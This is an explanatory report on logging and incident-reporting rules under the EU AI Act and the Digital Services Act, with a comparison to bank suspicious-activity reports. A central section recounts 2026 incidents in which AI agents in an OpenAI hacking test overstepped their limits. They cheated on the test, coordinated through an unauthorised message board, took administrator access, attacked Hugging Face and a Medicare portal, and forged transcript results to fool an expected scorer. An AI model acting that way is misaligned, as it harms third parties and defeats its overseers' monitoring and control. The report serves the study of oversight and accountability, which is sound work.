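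*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper on high-risk work that people and AI do together, argues that current logs mostly record inputs, outputs, model versions and errors, while many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to do what, or from oversight that nobody exercised. The paper says such logs are not enough to comply with the Act. This goes further than the wording of Article 12 clearly supports, because a regulator could accept a log of scores and versions as "relevant" to all three purposes. The retailer would still be wise to record what its recruiters do, since it may have to show that they exercised some judgment.

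The Act is more exact about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, typically by comparing faces on camera with a database. For these systems, Article 12 requires at least:

- the start and end of each use, with date and time;
- the reference database against which the system checked the input;
- the input data for which the search led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

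With these four items, a court could establish who confirmed that the man on camera was the suspect and which database his picture came from. When a search finds no match, the minimum list includes the time and the database but not the face that was searched for, so an officer who looked up a neighbour without success might leave no record of whom he was looking for.

### Two people for a face, one for a job application

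The last item on that list connects the log to procedural friction. *Article 14* in the Commission's edition forbids a deployer to act on a remote biometric identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A second officer who countersigns the first one's form without looking at the images has not separately verified the identification, but the log would look the same as if they had.

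The article exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person check where EU or national law considers the check disproportionate. Police and border forces are the most obvious users of this technology, so the rule's practical reach depends on what each country's law provides.

Police face another check when they search recorded material to identify someone, which the Act calls "post-remote" identification. In a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person, the Commission's text of *Article 26* requires them to request authorisation from a court, or an administrative authority subject to judicial review, beforehand or within 48 hours. They need no authorisation to make an initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence. If refused, they must stop the search at once and delete the personal data linked to it.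 Each use must be recorded in the police file, and deployers must send annual reports to two regulators, leaving out sensitive operational details. The Act specifies who records these uses and who may read the record, which it does for few other systems.

The hiring software needs only ordinary human oversight. Article 14 requires the provider to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The recruiter may therefore overrule the score, but the article doesn't require him to explain why he accepted or overruled it. Trials and field studies have tested whether human checks of this kind catch errors.

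### Who keeps the log, and for how long

Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires the Austrian provider to keep logs, and Article 26 requires the same of the French retailer, in both cases "to the extent such logs are under their control". Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

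If the software runs on the provider's servers, the provider may hold the full log while the retailer sees only a list of scores. The retailer then has little to keep, although it made the decision. A careful retailer would ask for a full copy in its contract, because the Act does not define "control" for cases where one company stores the log and another can download parts of it.

The six-month minimum is short for a hiring dispute. The retailer would have to keep the log entry of 3 March 2028 only until early September. In France, a person who suffers discrimination at work or in recruitment generally has five years from discovering it to sue. If the applicant learns in October that the retailer interviewed men with similar gaps in their careers, the entry that could settle the matter may already have been deleted. There is a good argument that an "appropriate" period for hiring software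 has to match the time in which people can complain, but the Act leaves that judgment to companies, which have an interest in a shorter period. Data protection law also gives them a reason to delete logs sooner, since they may not keep personal data longer than they need it.

The applicant will at least know that software was involved, because Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system on the list makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

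### From the log to the regulator

In most cases the log stays with the two companies. A regulator can ask the provider for it under Article 21 of the Act, giving reasons, but someone first has to suspect that something went wrong. The Act's main alert is the serious-incident report. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on sex discrimination in hiring.

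Suppose that on 10 May 2028 the retailer's personnel department compares the scores and concludes that the software has been marking down women with career breaks. Article 26 requires the retailer to inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the relevant market surveillance authorities (the national regulators that enforce product rules). If the retailer has reason to think that normal use of the software presents a risk, it must also suspend that use.

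The provider must then report to the authority of the country where the incident occurred, in this case France. Under *Article 73* in the Commission's edition, it has to do so as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. There are also outer limits, which run from the day on which the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

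| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious incidents in general | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

The provider of the hiring software would normally have until 25 May to report the fault. It could have only two days if the same fault had harmed applicants in several countries, because the Act defines a widespread infringement largely by its effects across borders. A provider that is not ready may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

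The French authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures, which under EU product law can include withdrawing a product from the market. Because the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the public bodies that protect them, such as an equality body. It must notify the Commission whether or not it has acted. The provider has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must inform the authorities before altering the software in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It doesn't have to wait for their permission, so this rule preserves the evidence only briefly.

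If the Austrian company also developed the general-purpose AI model inside its software, then under the Omnibus the report goes instead to the European Commission's AI Office, which passes the information to the authority in the provider's home country. The regulator in France, whose residents lost the interviews, is then no longer the first to hear from the provider. An equality body that wants the documents has to request them from the market surveillance authority, unless other law allows it to approach the companies directly.

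The hardest judgment, whether an incident is "serious", comes before any of these deadlines. The article *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises this threshold as vague. One unfair rejection may breach discrimination law, but a company could describe it as a recruiter's mistake, or as a low score with an innocent explanation. Only a comparison of many applications would show a pattern. The reporting system therefore depends on the company, which has the most to lose, searching its own logs for a pattern and concluding that it has found one.

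The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance on reporting serious AI incidents by 2 August 2025. It published a draft for comment that September, along with a reporting template (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists several aims for the reporting duty, including warning authorities early of harmful patterns and making providers, and to some extent users, take responsibility.

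The Omnibus delayed the part of the Act that contains the logging duties and the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Article 73, which covers incident reporting, is in a different part that keeps the general starting date of 2 August 2026. On a plain reading, the duty to report incidents with high-risk systems has therefore taken effect before the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

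### Tamper-evidence and the draft standards

Article 12 doesn't require changes to a log to be detectable, and it doesn't mention hashes, signatures or copies held by outsiders. If the Austrian provider kept its log in an ordinary database and an employee deleted the entries for women with career breaks in April 2028, the system would still have recorded events automatically, as the article requires.

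A regulator could argue that the Act implicitly requires tamper-evident logs, because logs must ensure a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and a record that anyone can edit unnoticed provides little traceability. Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. That protects against intruders much more than against a provider that edits its own log, which is the case where tamper-evidence matters most. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, a company that wants to be safe should use a hash chain and deposit the hashes elsewhere, which costs little, but a company that prefers an editable log has an arguable defence.

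Technical standards could close the gap. Companies don't have to follow them, but a company that meets a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. Two draft standards deal with logging. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, describes how to log events in AI systems in general, and the European one, EN 18229-1, refers to it and connects it to the Act. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the two organisations divide the work this way to avoid writing the same standard twice. In June 2026 the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was out for comment.

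The draft international standard, published in Europe as CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), adds much of the detail that Article 12 lacks. It sets out three groups of events that should trigger a log entry. Some come from normal operation, such as software errors, unusual inputs, and users' requests and their outcomes. Others come from automated monitoring, including signs of unwanted bias and of "model drift", a change in how well a model performs over time. The rest come from human oversight. For the hiring software, a bias trigger could have produced an entry weeks before the personnel department made its comparison, if somebody had set the software to compare men's and women's scores.

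The draft also separates required from recommended information and has rules on who may see the logs, including third parties. Its table of contents has headings for security and privacy and for storage and access, but none for tamper-evidence, so any rule on tamper-evidence would have to come under one of those headings.

According to the draft's introduction, logging costs money and can slow a system down, and developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until the system is running. What is relevant may also change later. Yet a log's fields need to be chosen in advance, so in practice the retailer and its supplier would have to start with a generous set and review it often.

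*A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, from the German engineering association VDE, lists what EN 18229-1 covers: how to implement logging, how to use risk management to choose which events to log, what deployers need for monitoring, what belongs in the instructions for use, and the rules for remote biometric identification. Because the provider chooses events through risk management, its own risk assessment determines much of what the log contains. If the Austrian company never identified career breaks as a risk, its log may not record them.

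### A logging duty already in force

Nobody can yet test how companies behave under the AI Act's logging rules, but the EU already has a comparable duty for online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform must give the user a statement of reasons when it removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account. Article 24(5) also requires the platform to send the statement, without personal data, to a public database run by the Commission. The largest platforms began sending statements in September 2023 and most others followed in February 2024, though small companies are exempt.

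This duty is stricter than the one for high-risk AI in two ways. A copy of each record leaves the company without anyone having to ask for it, and the platforms don't choose the format. Each entry in the DSA Transparency Database has fields for:

- the restriction, such as removal, demotion or suspension, with its dates and the countries where it applies;
- the ground, which is either a law or the platform's own terms, and a category such as pornography or illegal speech;
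- the type of content, and the facts on which the platform relied;
- whether the platform acted on a complaint or on its own initiative;
- whether software detected the content, and whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated.

The database doesn't include the moderated content, so a reader can see that a platform removed a video as hate speech by fully automated means but can't watch the video to judge whether the platform was right. This is like a log of the office agent's emails that records each check but leaves out the email.

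The Commission defends this arrangement on the grounds of scale and openness. The DSA's preamble lists the aims as transparency, scrutiny of moderation decisions and monitoring of the spread of illegal content. Before 2023, outsiders mostly relied on summary reports in which each platform chose what to count. Now anyone can download individual records from competing companies in one format, soon after the decisions are made.

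Platforms submit millions of records a day. *The DSA's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) counted 353 million from eight large social media platforms in the database's first 100 days, or about 3.5 million a day. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi and colleagues, 2025) counted 1.58 billion from eight platforms over eight months around the June 2024 European elections, or roughly 6.5 million a day. No regulator can read records at that rate, so any scrutiny has to be statistical.

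### What researchers found in the records

Statistics on moderation decisions depend on accurate entries, and early studies found serious problems with those entries. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2024) analysed 156 million statements from two months. Platforms reported that software both detected and decided most cases, but X, formerly Twitter, reported using no automation. TikTok recorded more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X. Part of that gap may reflect real differences in what the two services moderate, but its size suggests that they also defined a decision differently.

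Trujillo and colleagues compared the database with the platforms' own transparency reports. They found that a considerable part of the data was inconsistent, most of all at X. They partly blamed the database's structure, which did not fully suit what platforms had to report. This comparison is the most useful test in the literature, because only a second source can reveal an entry that wrongly describes a decision as human. But the platforms supplied both sources, so agreement between them would not have proved either right.

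*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024), a legal study of 131 million statements from November 2023, reached a similar conclusion. It found some gains in transparency but considered compliance problematic, because the database's structure left platforms a lot of discretion. A platform that removes an insult can record it as illegal speech or as a breach of its own terms. If it always cites its terms, the public record will show very little illegal content, however much is on the site.

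In the election study, Shahi and colleagues examined whether platforms had moderated differently around the vote. They found no significant change in the records, but they could not tell whether the platforms had not changed their moderation or the database was too coarse to reveal a change.

All of these studies use records from 2023 and 2024. The Commission has since introduced common templates for the platforms' transparency reports, which applied from July 2025, and adapted the database to match. These changes should make the reports and the database easier to compare, and they address part of the criticism about structure, but they can't ensure that platforms describe their use of automation truthfully.

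### Enforcement and individual challenges

The best-known sanctions and court cases under the DSA rest on evidence other than the Transparency Database. In December 2025 the Commission imposed its first fine under the law, €120 million against X, over the design of the blue checkmark, the platform's advertising archive and its refusal to give researchers access to public data. The fine did not cover X's entries in the database, which researchers had criticised for two years.

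In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher whose account X had made harder to find after he posted about a proposed EU law. The court found that X had not explained the restriction properly. The dispute concerned what X had told Mekić himself, and he could challenge the explanation because he knew which account was affected and what he had posted. A reader of the public database would have known neither.

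## What the records showed in the AI agent incidents of 2026

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could exploit software flaws, and many of the agents looked for ways to cheat on the test. OpenAI had extensive records of what its agents were doing, but it did not connect the agents with the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed a break-in.

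OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on 26 August. It had invited METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR published their findings the same day as OpenAI's report, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

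### What investigators could reconstruct

The test involved tens of thousands of agents, and OpenAI intended each to work alone. Many discovered that they could leave notes for one another in a shared software store inside the company and used it as a message board.

METR worked mainly from a copy of the main board and a set of about 1,300 transcripts. The board copy had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, which METR reassembled into more than 70,000 messages and files. Each transcript contained one agent's actions and written reasoning. METR concluded from these records that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

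The two records were much more useful together. For example, after an agent posted working Hugging Face credentials to the board on 10 July, METR could use both records to identify the agent that had found them and, with less certainty, the one that had asked it to look.

METR also searched the transcripts for agents that tried to warn a human. It found none, though between three and six considered it in their written reasoning. Even if that reasoning was incomplete, an attempt to contact someone should have appeared among the agent's actions.

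Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the intruder from its own logs. Adrien Carreira, an employee who worked on the company's technical report, concluded that the agent was mapping out what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

Nobody had designed the message board as an audit trail. If the agents had coordinated through a channel that didn't save messages, METR would have had no second record to check the transcripts against.

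### Gaps and forged entries

The transcripts lacked some very basic information, including the times of individual actions. They gave only approximate start and end times for each agent's run, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the rest in the time available. METR had to estimate when each action happened from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for instance by running a command that displays the date. It checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

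Some transcripts broke off early, and some lost recent activity when the test system reset an agent's working environment. METR estimates that it saw a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board. An earlier board existed in a version of the software store that OpenAI replaced on 6 July after an outage. OpenAI says it preserved the old storage, but METR saw only one transcript from before the replacement.

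The copy of the main board dates from 20 July. By then, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board, so they could have changed or deleted messages. METR considers this unlikely but can't rule it out. If OpenAI had given an outside party a hash of the board each day, METR could have checked whether the messages from 8 to 13 July had changed since.

The agents forged some entries in the transcripts. In one test, an agent entered a command that should have printed the word "REAL", but the transcript shows the result as "SPOOFTEST". METR found forged results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The agents were preparing to deceive an automated scorer, which they wrongly expected to read the transcripts. All the forgeries METR found were small and obvious experiments, though a more skilful one would have been harder to spot.

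A hash chain would not have caught the forged results, because they were already false when they were recorded. Keeping the recorder separate from the agents, as Sharif proposes, did help protect past entries. Agents could edit log files inside their own environments, but a different mechanism produced the transcripts that METR read, and METR found no case in which an agent had altered a past entry. The forged results show that the recorder also needs a trustworthy source for what each command returned.

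OpenAI writes that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, but METR found forged results in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. These statements are hard to reconcile, though they could both be true if the graders and monitors use logs other than those transcripts. Neither report explains the discrepancy, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

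There was also far too much material for three people to read. METR gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR found no sign that the model lied but isn't confident that METR would have caught a lie.

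### Who chose the evidence

OpenAI selected the transcripts. METR began with about 80 of them and a partial copy of the board. When METR asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and the full board before the end of METR's first visit.

METR used messages from the board to check whether the selection of transcripts was complete. It took 100 messages at random, picked out the 15 that concerned Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. It could find who had written only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts METR had been studying contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

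OpenAI then gave METR 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the earlier ones. This time it used a simple search for any agent that had interacted with the main board. METR sampled another 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them and a likely author for six more. METR learned of the successful forgeries only on this last visit.

OpenAI deserves credit for supplying more each time, since the earlier reports would have been easier to dismiss as incomplete. But it was free to refuse, could remove any non-public information from the published text, and limited METR to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR states that, except where it says otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was removed. METR took no payment, though it used free computing worth about \$400,000. It admits that when drafting and editing it took account of the risk of discouraging other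 companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its conclusions.

The larger restriction was on the questions METR could investigate. It agreed on seven with OpenAI, nearly all about what the agents did and why. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. METR had argued in July for a broader kind of investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wanted outsiders to trace such behaviour to its origins in training and judge whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take months. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, METR's report as posted on the forum LessWrong, wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates air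 crashes, with a law requiring this if companies won't agree to it.

As a result, no outsider has published a review of how OpenAI's staff handled the warnings they received, and the only detailed account is the company's own.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

By that account, people and monitoring tools detected the agents' behaviour several times before the attack. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert because something was scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to the hacking test and found that the agents were using the software store as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

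On 5 July another alert followed the outage. This time responders found that somebody had taken over the store with administrator rights. They shut the store down, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with tighter controls. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or grasp its importance. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

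OpenAI's list of key events contains no alert during the attack. On 17 July, after reading Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected its own data.

The alert that eventually led responders to link the test to a break-in at Hugging Face came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later, and in that time agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from a company store. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved elsewhere, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. The two companies' records matched, as Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in and had seen the address of OpenAI's software store during its investigation.

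The main failure was in internal escalation. The June alert reached people who understood what was happening, but they did not stop the test or make sure their leaders knew about the board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a company that missed some signs and failed to act on others.

OpenAI says that this kind of behaviour did not fit neatly into its categories for safety or security incidents, and that its monitoring of models' reasoning had concentrated on agents that write code for its staff. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. This defence has some merit, because an agent that scans a network during a hacking test can look as if it is doing its job, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. That makes the decision of 27 June easier to understand,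 but it is a weaker excuse for restarting on 7 July, when responders already knew that agents had taken over part of the company's own infrastructure.

### Twelve weeks to tell the Australian government

Hugging Face itself discovered the break-in to its systems. In June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on health got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read internal files. It also accessed other government systems. OpenAI says its review found no access to patients' records.

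Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timing from emails released to parliament. The agent got into the portal on 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States). OpenAI had documented the access by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September, and staff saw the message the next day.

The notification email went out 83 days after the access to the statistics portal. OpenAI had evidence of the access, since it found it by reviewing its models' activity, but that discovery came up to 54 days after the access. At least 29 more days passed before the email was sent. By comparison, the EU's AI Act generally allows 15 days for reporting a serious incident, though access to a statistics portal might not count as one.

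The message was also easy to overlook. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian summary of reporting by Guardian Australia, describes a five-paragraph email sent to a mailbox that staff checked once a day. OpenAI presented the matter as a security vulnerability it had found while reviewing its models' activity. It did explain that a model had run instructions on the server and read internal files, but a hurried official could have mistaken the email for a routine tip about faulty software. OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI to write parts of it, but people checked and sent the final version.

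OpenAI could have told the Australian government directly when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, but the breach did not come up. The Czech magazine Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that Australia left companies free to decide whether to disclose such incidents.

### Delays in four incidents

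Two other developers disclosed incidents in the same months. On 30 July, according to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that its models had breached three organisations during wrongly configured tests dating back to April. In September, Google confirmed an incident from May. In both cases, it is clear only when the incidents began and when the company disclosed them.

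| Incident | Event | Developer aware | Affected party told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July, after it had found the attack itself | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | September |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | – | – | 30 July |
| Google | May | – | – | September |

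OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' part in the attack nine days after the attack began, on the same day that OpenAI recognised it. In the Medicare case, detection and notification were both delayed. Anthropic took at least three months to announce its earliest breach, and Google took between three and five months to confirm its incident. Those intervals alone can't show whether the delay was in detecting an incident or in disclosing it.

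Hugging Face's case was the quickest. The company had already gone public and had good logs, so it could compare the credentials and confirm the connection within hours. A smaller organisation without such records would have depended entirely on OpenAI, as Services Australia did.

### Consequences so far

OpenAI blocked the hacking test on 20 July. Five days later it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, along with models derived from it. It paused training more widely for two weeks in August and again in September.

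OpenAI now also uses software to monitor the reasoning and actions of its most advanced models during training and testing, and aims to cover every task in which a model has access to tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts go to someone on duty at any hour. If the people alerted can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

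Responders used to need a reason to stop a test and now need one to let it continue. This is an improvement, but it might not have changed the outcome on 27 June. The responders knew that day's alert was correct but judged that the activity didn't justify stopping the test. Under the new approach, the outcome would have depended on how OpenAI classed the severity of agents using an unauthorised message board, and it was still writing those definitions in August. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate when it already knew what to look for.

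US Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. He called the company's decision to continue testing after detecting the behaviour reckless, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Democrats also made inquiries.

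In mid-October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Unlike METR, the FTC can demand records that a company would prefer to withhold. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the day before the subpoenas were reported, alleging that it broke consumer law, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. These actions had produced no published findings by then.

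The Australian case has moved faster. OpenAI apologised in late September, and on 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Altman did not attend, according to Pearlman (2026), *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Kwon admitted that OpenAI should have told those affected much sooner and promised immediate reporting in future. When a member asked whether AI had written the email to Services Australia, Kwon said he didn't think so but would check.

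Later in October the committee's leaders wrote to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese. They recommended clear deadlines for reporting incidents and independent safety audits with access to company systems, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate rapid review. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* describes plans for a regulator that can evaluate models and impose penalties, a duty to report harm caused by AI, and some protection for companies that report on time. The government will also consider making it a crime to fail to prevent serious harm by an AI system.

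None of this is likely to affect OpenAI's position in the Medicare case. The federal police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and the agent does not appear to have broken any existing law. Albanese called the incident minor.

The government has not decided how long companies will have to report an incident, or when that period will begin. If it begins when a company becomes aware of the incident, a short deadline would have removed most of the 29-day delay after OpenAI documented the Medicare access. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that, when OpenAI had the evidence but had not yet found it.

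## Alerts to compliance departments: bank reports of suspicious transactions

American banks have long had reporting deadlines like those Australia is considering for AI companies. A bank that suspects a customer of money laundering or certain other crimes must file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. Software often flags the transaction first, then the bank's staff decide whether it is suspicious, and the police may use the report later. Economists and auditors have studied these reports for about 20 years, so there is far more evidence on them than on alerts about AI systems.

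### From a cash deposit to a police database

Suppose a café owner deposits \$9,500 in cash on each of four days in two weeks. US banks must report cash transactions of more than \$10,000 in a day, and it is illegal to split up a larger sum to avoid that report. The bank's monitoring software has a rule for repeated deposits just under \$10,000, and the fourth deposit sets off an alert.

Practice varies between banks, but an analyst typically looks at the alert first. She might see that the café always deposits about this much in summer and close the alert. If she can't explain the deposits, she passes the case to an investigator, who goes through the owner's other accounts and recommends whether to report him. A compliance officer or a committee then decides.

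On 9 October 2025, FinCEN and four other regulators issued answers to common questions, explaining that deposits close to \$10,000 don't by themselves require a report (FinCEN, 2025). The bank must file one if the deposits total at least \$5,000 and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer arranged them to avoid the cash report. If a cashier remembered the café owner asking how much he could pay in without paperwork, the bank would have to file.

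A bank has 30 days to file a report after first detecting facts that may justify one, or up to 60 if it can't identify a suspect. Under guidance for US bank examiners, this period starts when the bank has reason to suspect something, which may come only after a review. The guidance recommends that the review be prompt. An alert may therefore wait three weeks in a queue before the 30 days begin. OpenAI's delay over the Medicare portal also began with evidence that nobody had yet looked at.

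Federal law forbids the bank to tell the café owner that it has reported him, because a launderer who knew would move his money. But the ban also means that the café owner, who is the person most likely to notice a mistake in the report, can't correct it. The veteran with asthma could appeal because he knew that the VA had refused his claim.

The report goes into FinCEN's database. Most law enforcement agencies search the database through FinCEN's online portal, while the FBI, the tax authority and some other heavy users hold copies of the data, according to *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. An investigator may find the café owner's report the next day, in five years or never. American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says* gives GAO's figures from 2020: more than 85% of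 federal law enforcement agencies had direct access to the database, but only 54% of state agencies and 1% of local ones did. Agencies without direct access have to ask FinCEN or a state coordinator to search for them.

### When the bank decides not to report

If the bank decides that the café owner is innocent, it doesn't have to record why. FinCEN confirmed this in October 2025. It had encouraged such records since 2006 but had not required them. It advised that a short statement is usually enough for banks that choose to keep them. Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports* quotes Treasury Under Secretary Hurley acknowledging the industry's complaint about an "increasingly onerous level of documentation".

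FinCEN also clarified that banks have no duty to conduct a separate review of each customer they have already reported. In 2000 it had suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days, and over time people came to read this suggestion as requiring such reviews.

The banks have a fair point about cost, since spending five minutes explaining each of 100,000 closed alerts would take staff more than 8,000 hours. But without any record, an examiner can't distinguish a considered decision from an alert that somebody closed unread. A sensible compromise would be to log who closed each alert and when, with a reason chosen from a short list, and to require a written explanation only for cases that reached an investigator.

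### Why most alerts are wrong

Imagine a bank that handles 10 million transactions a year, of which 1 in 10,000 is illicit. Its software flags 90% of the illicit transactions and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. Those error rates look good, but nearly all the alerts are false:

- **Illicit transactions:** 10,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1,000
- **Correct alerts:** 90% of 1,000 = 900
- **False alerts:** 1% of 9,999,000 = 99,990
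- **Precision:** 900 ÷ 100,890 = about 0.9%

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. Here, analysts would have to close about 111 false alerts for every correct one, because legitimate transactions far outnumber illicit ones. If 1 transaction in 1,000 were illicit, the same software would have a precision of about 8%. The same arithmetic applies to AI companies that report users to the police or child-protection bodies, and to software that monitors AI agents for rare misconduct.

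The bank can set a stricter threshold, so that the software flags only the more suspicious transactions. This produces fewer false alerts but misses more crime. The error rates in the second and third rows below are invented, and the hours are based on an analyst spending 30 minutes on each alert.

| Threshold | Illicit caught | Illicit missed | False alerts | Precision | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
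| Flags 90% of illicit, 1% of legitimate | 900 | 100 | 99,990 | 0.9% | 50,445 |
| Flags 70% of illicit, 0.1% of legitimate | 700 | 300 | 9,999 | 6.5% | 5,350 |
| Flags 50% of illicit, 0.01% of legitimate | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 33% | 750 |

The first tightening saves about 225 hours for each extra illicit transaction missed, while the second saves only about 23. Many banks would accept the first and hesitate over the second, but the right choice depends on how much harm the missed transactions do.

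The choice of setting also depends on how many analysts the bank has. Reviewing all 100,890 alerts from the first setting would take about 28 analysts working 1,800 hours a year. A bank with ten analysts could review only 36,000 of them, and would find about 320 illicit transactions if it reviewed them in no particular order. With the second setting, three analysts could review every alert and find 700 illicit transactions.

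The bank can count its false alerts and staff hours, but it can hardly measure how many illicit transactions it misses. In the first setting, 100 remain among the 9.9 million transactions that the software didn't flag, so a random check of 10,000 unflagged transactions would probably find none. Managers discussing whether to tighten the threshold therefore have figures for the savings but not for most of the harm.

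Firms that sell monitoring software commonly estimate that 90% or more of banks' alerts are false, but they have a commercial interest in the figure. "False" often means only that the bank didn't file a report, which doesn't prove the customer innocent.

### How heavier fines can leave police with less information

A bank may have to pay a large fine if it fails to report money laundering, but it normally pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006), the economist Előd Takáts shows how this imbalance can make the reports useless.

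In his model, a bank can pay to examine a transaction, which gives it an imperfect indication of whether the transaction is money laundering. It then decides whether to report. The authority sees only whether a report exists and chooses how hard to investigate. If it uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank. The bank will therefore report even a transaction that looks clean if

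*chance that it is laundering × chance that the authority finds out × fine > cost of reporting.*

As an invented example, suppose that 1% of transactions are laundering and the bank's examination is right 90% of the time. A transaction that looks suspicious then has an 8.3% chance of being laundering, and one that looks clean has a 0.11% chance. The authority's effort is proportional to these chances, so if it uncovers the truth about 74% of reported transactions, it does so for only 1% of the others. Each report costs the bank \$50.

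With a fine of \$1 million, not reporting a transaction costs the bank \$833 on average if the transaction looks suspicious and about \$11 if it looks clean, so the bank reports only the suspicious ones. The authority can concentrate on the reported transactions, and it catches 67% of the laundering.

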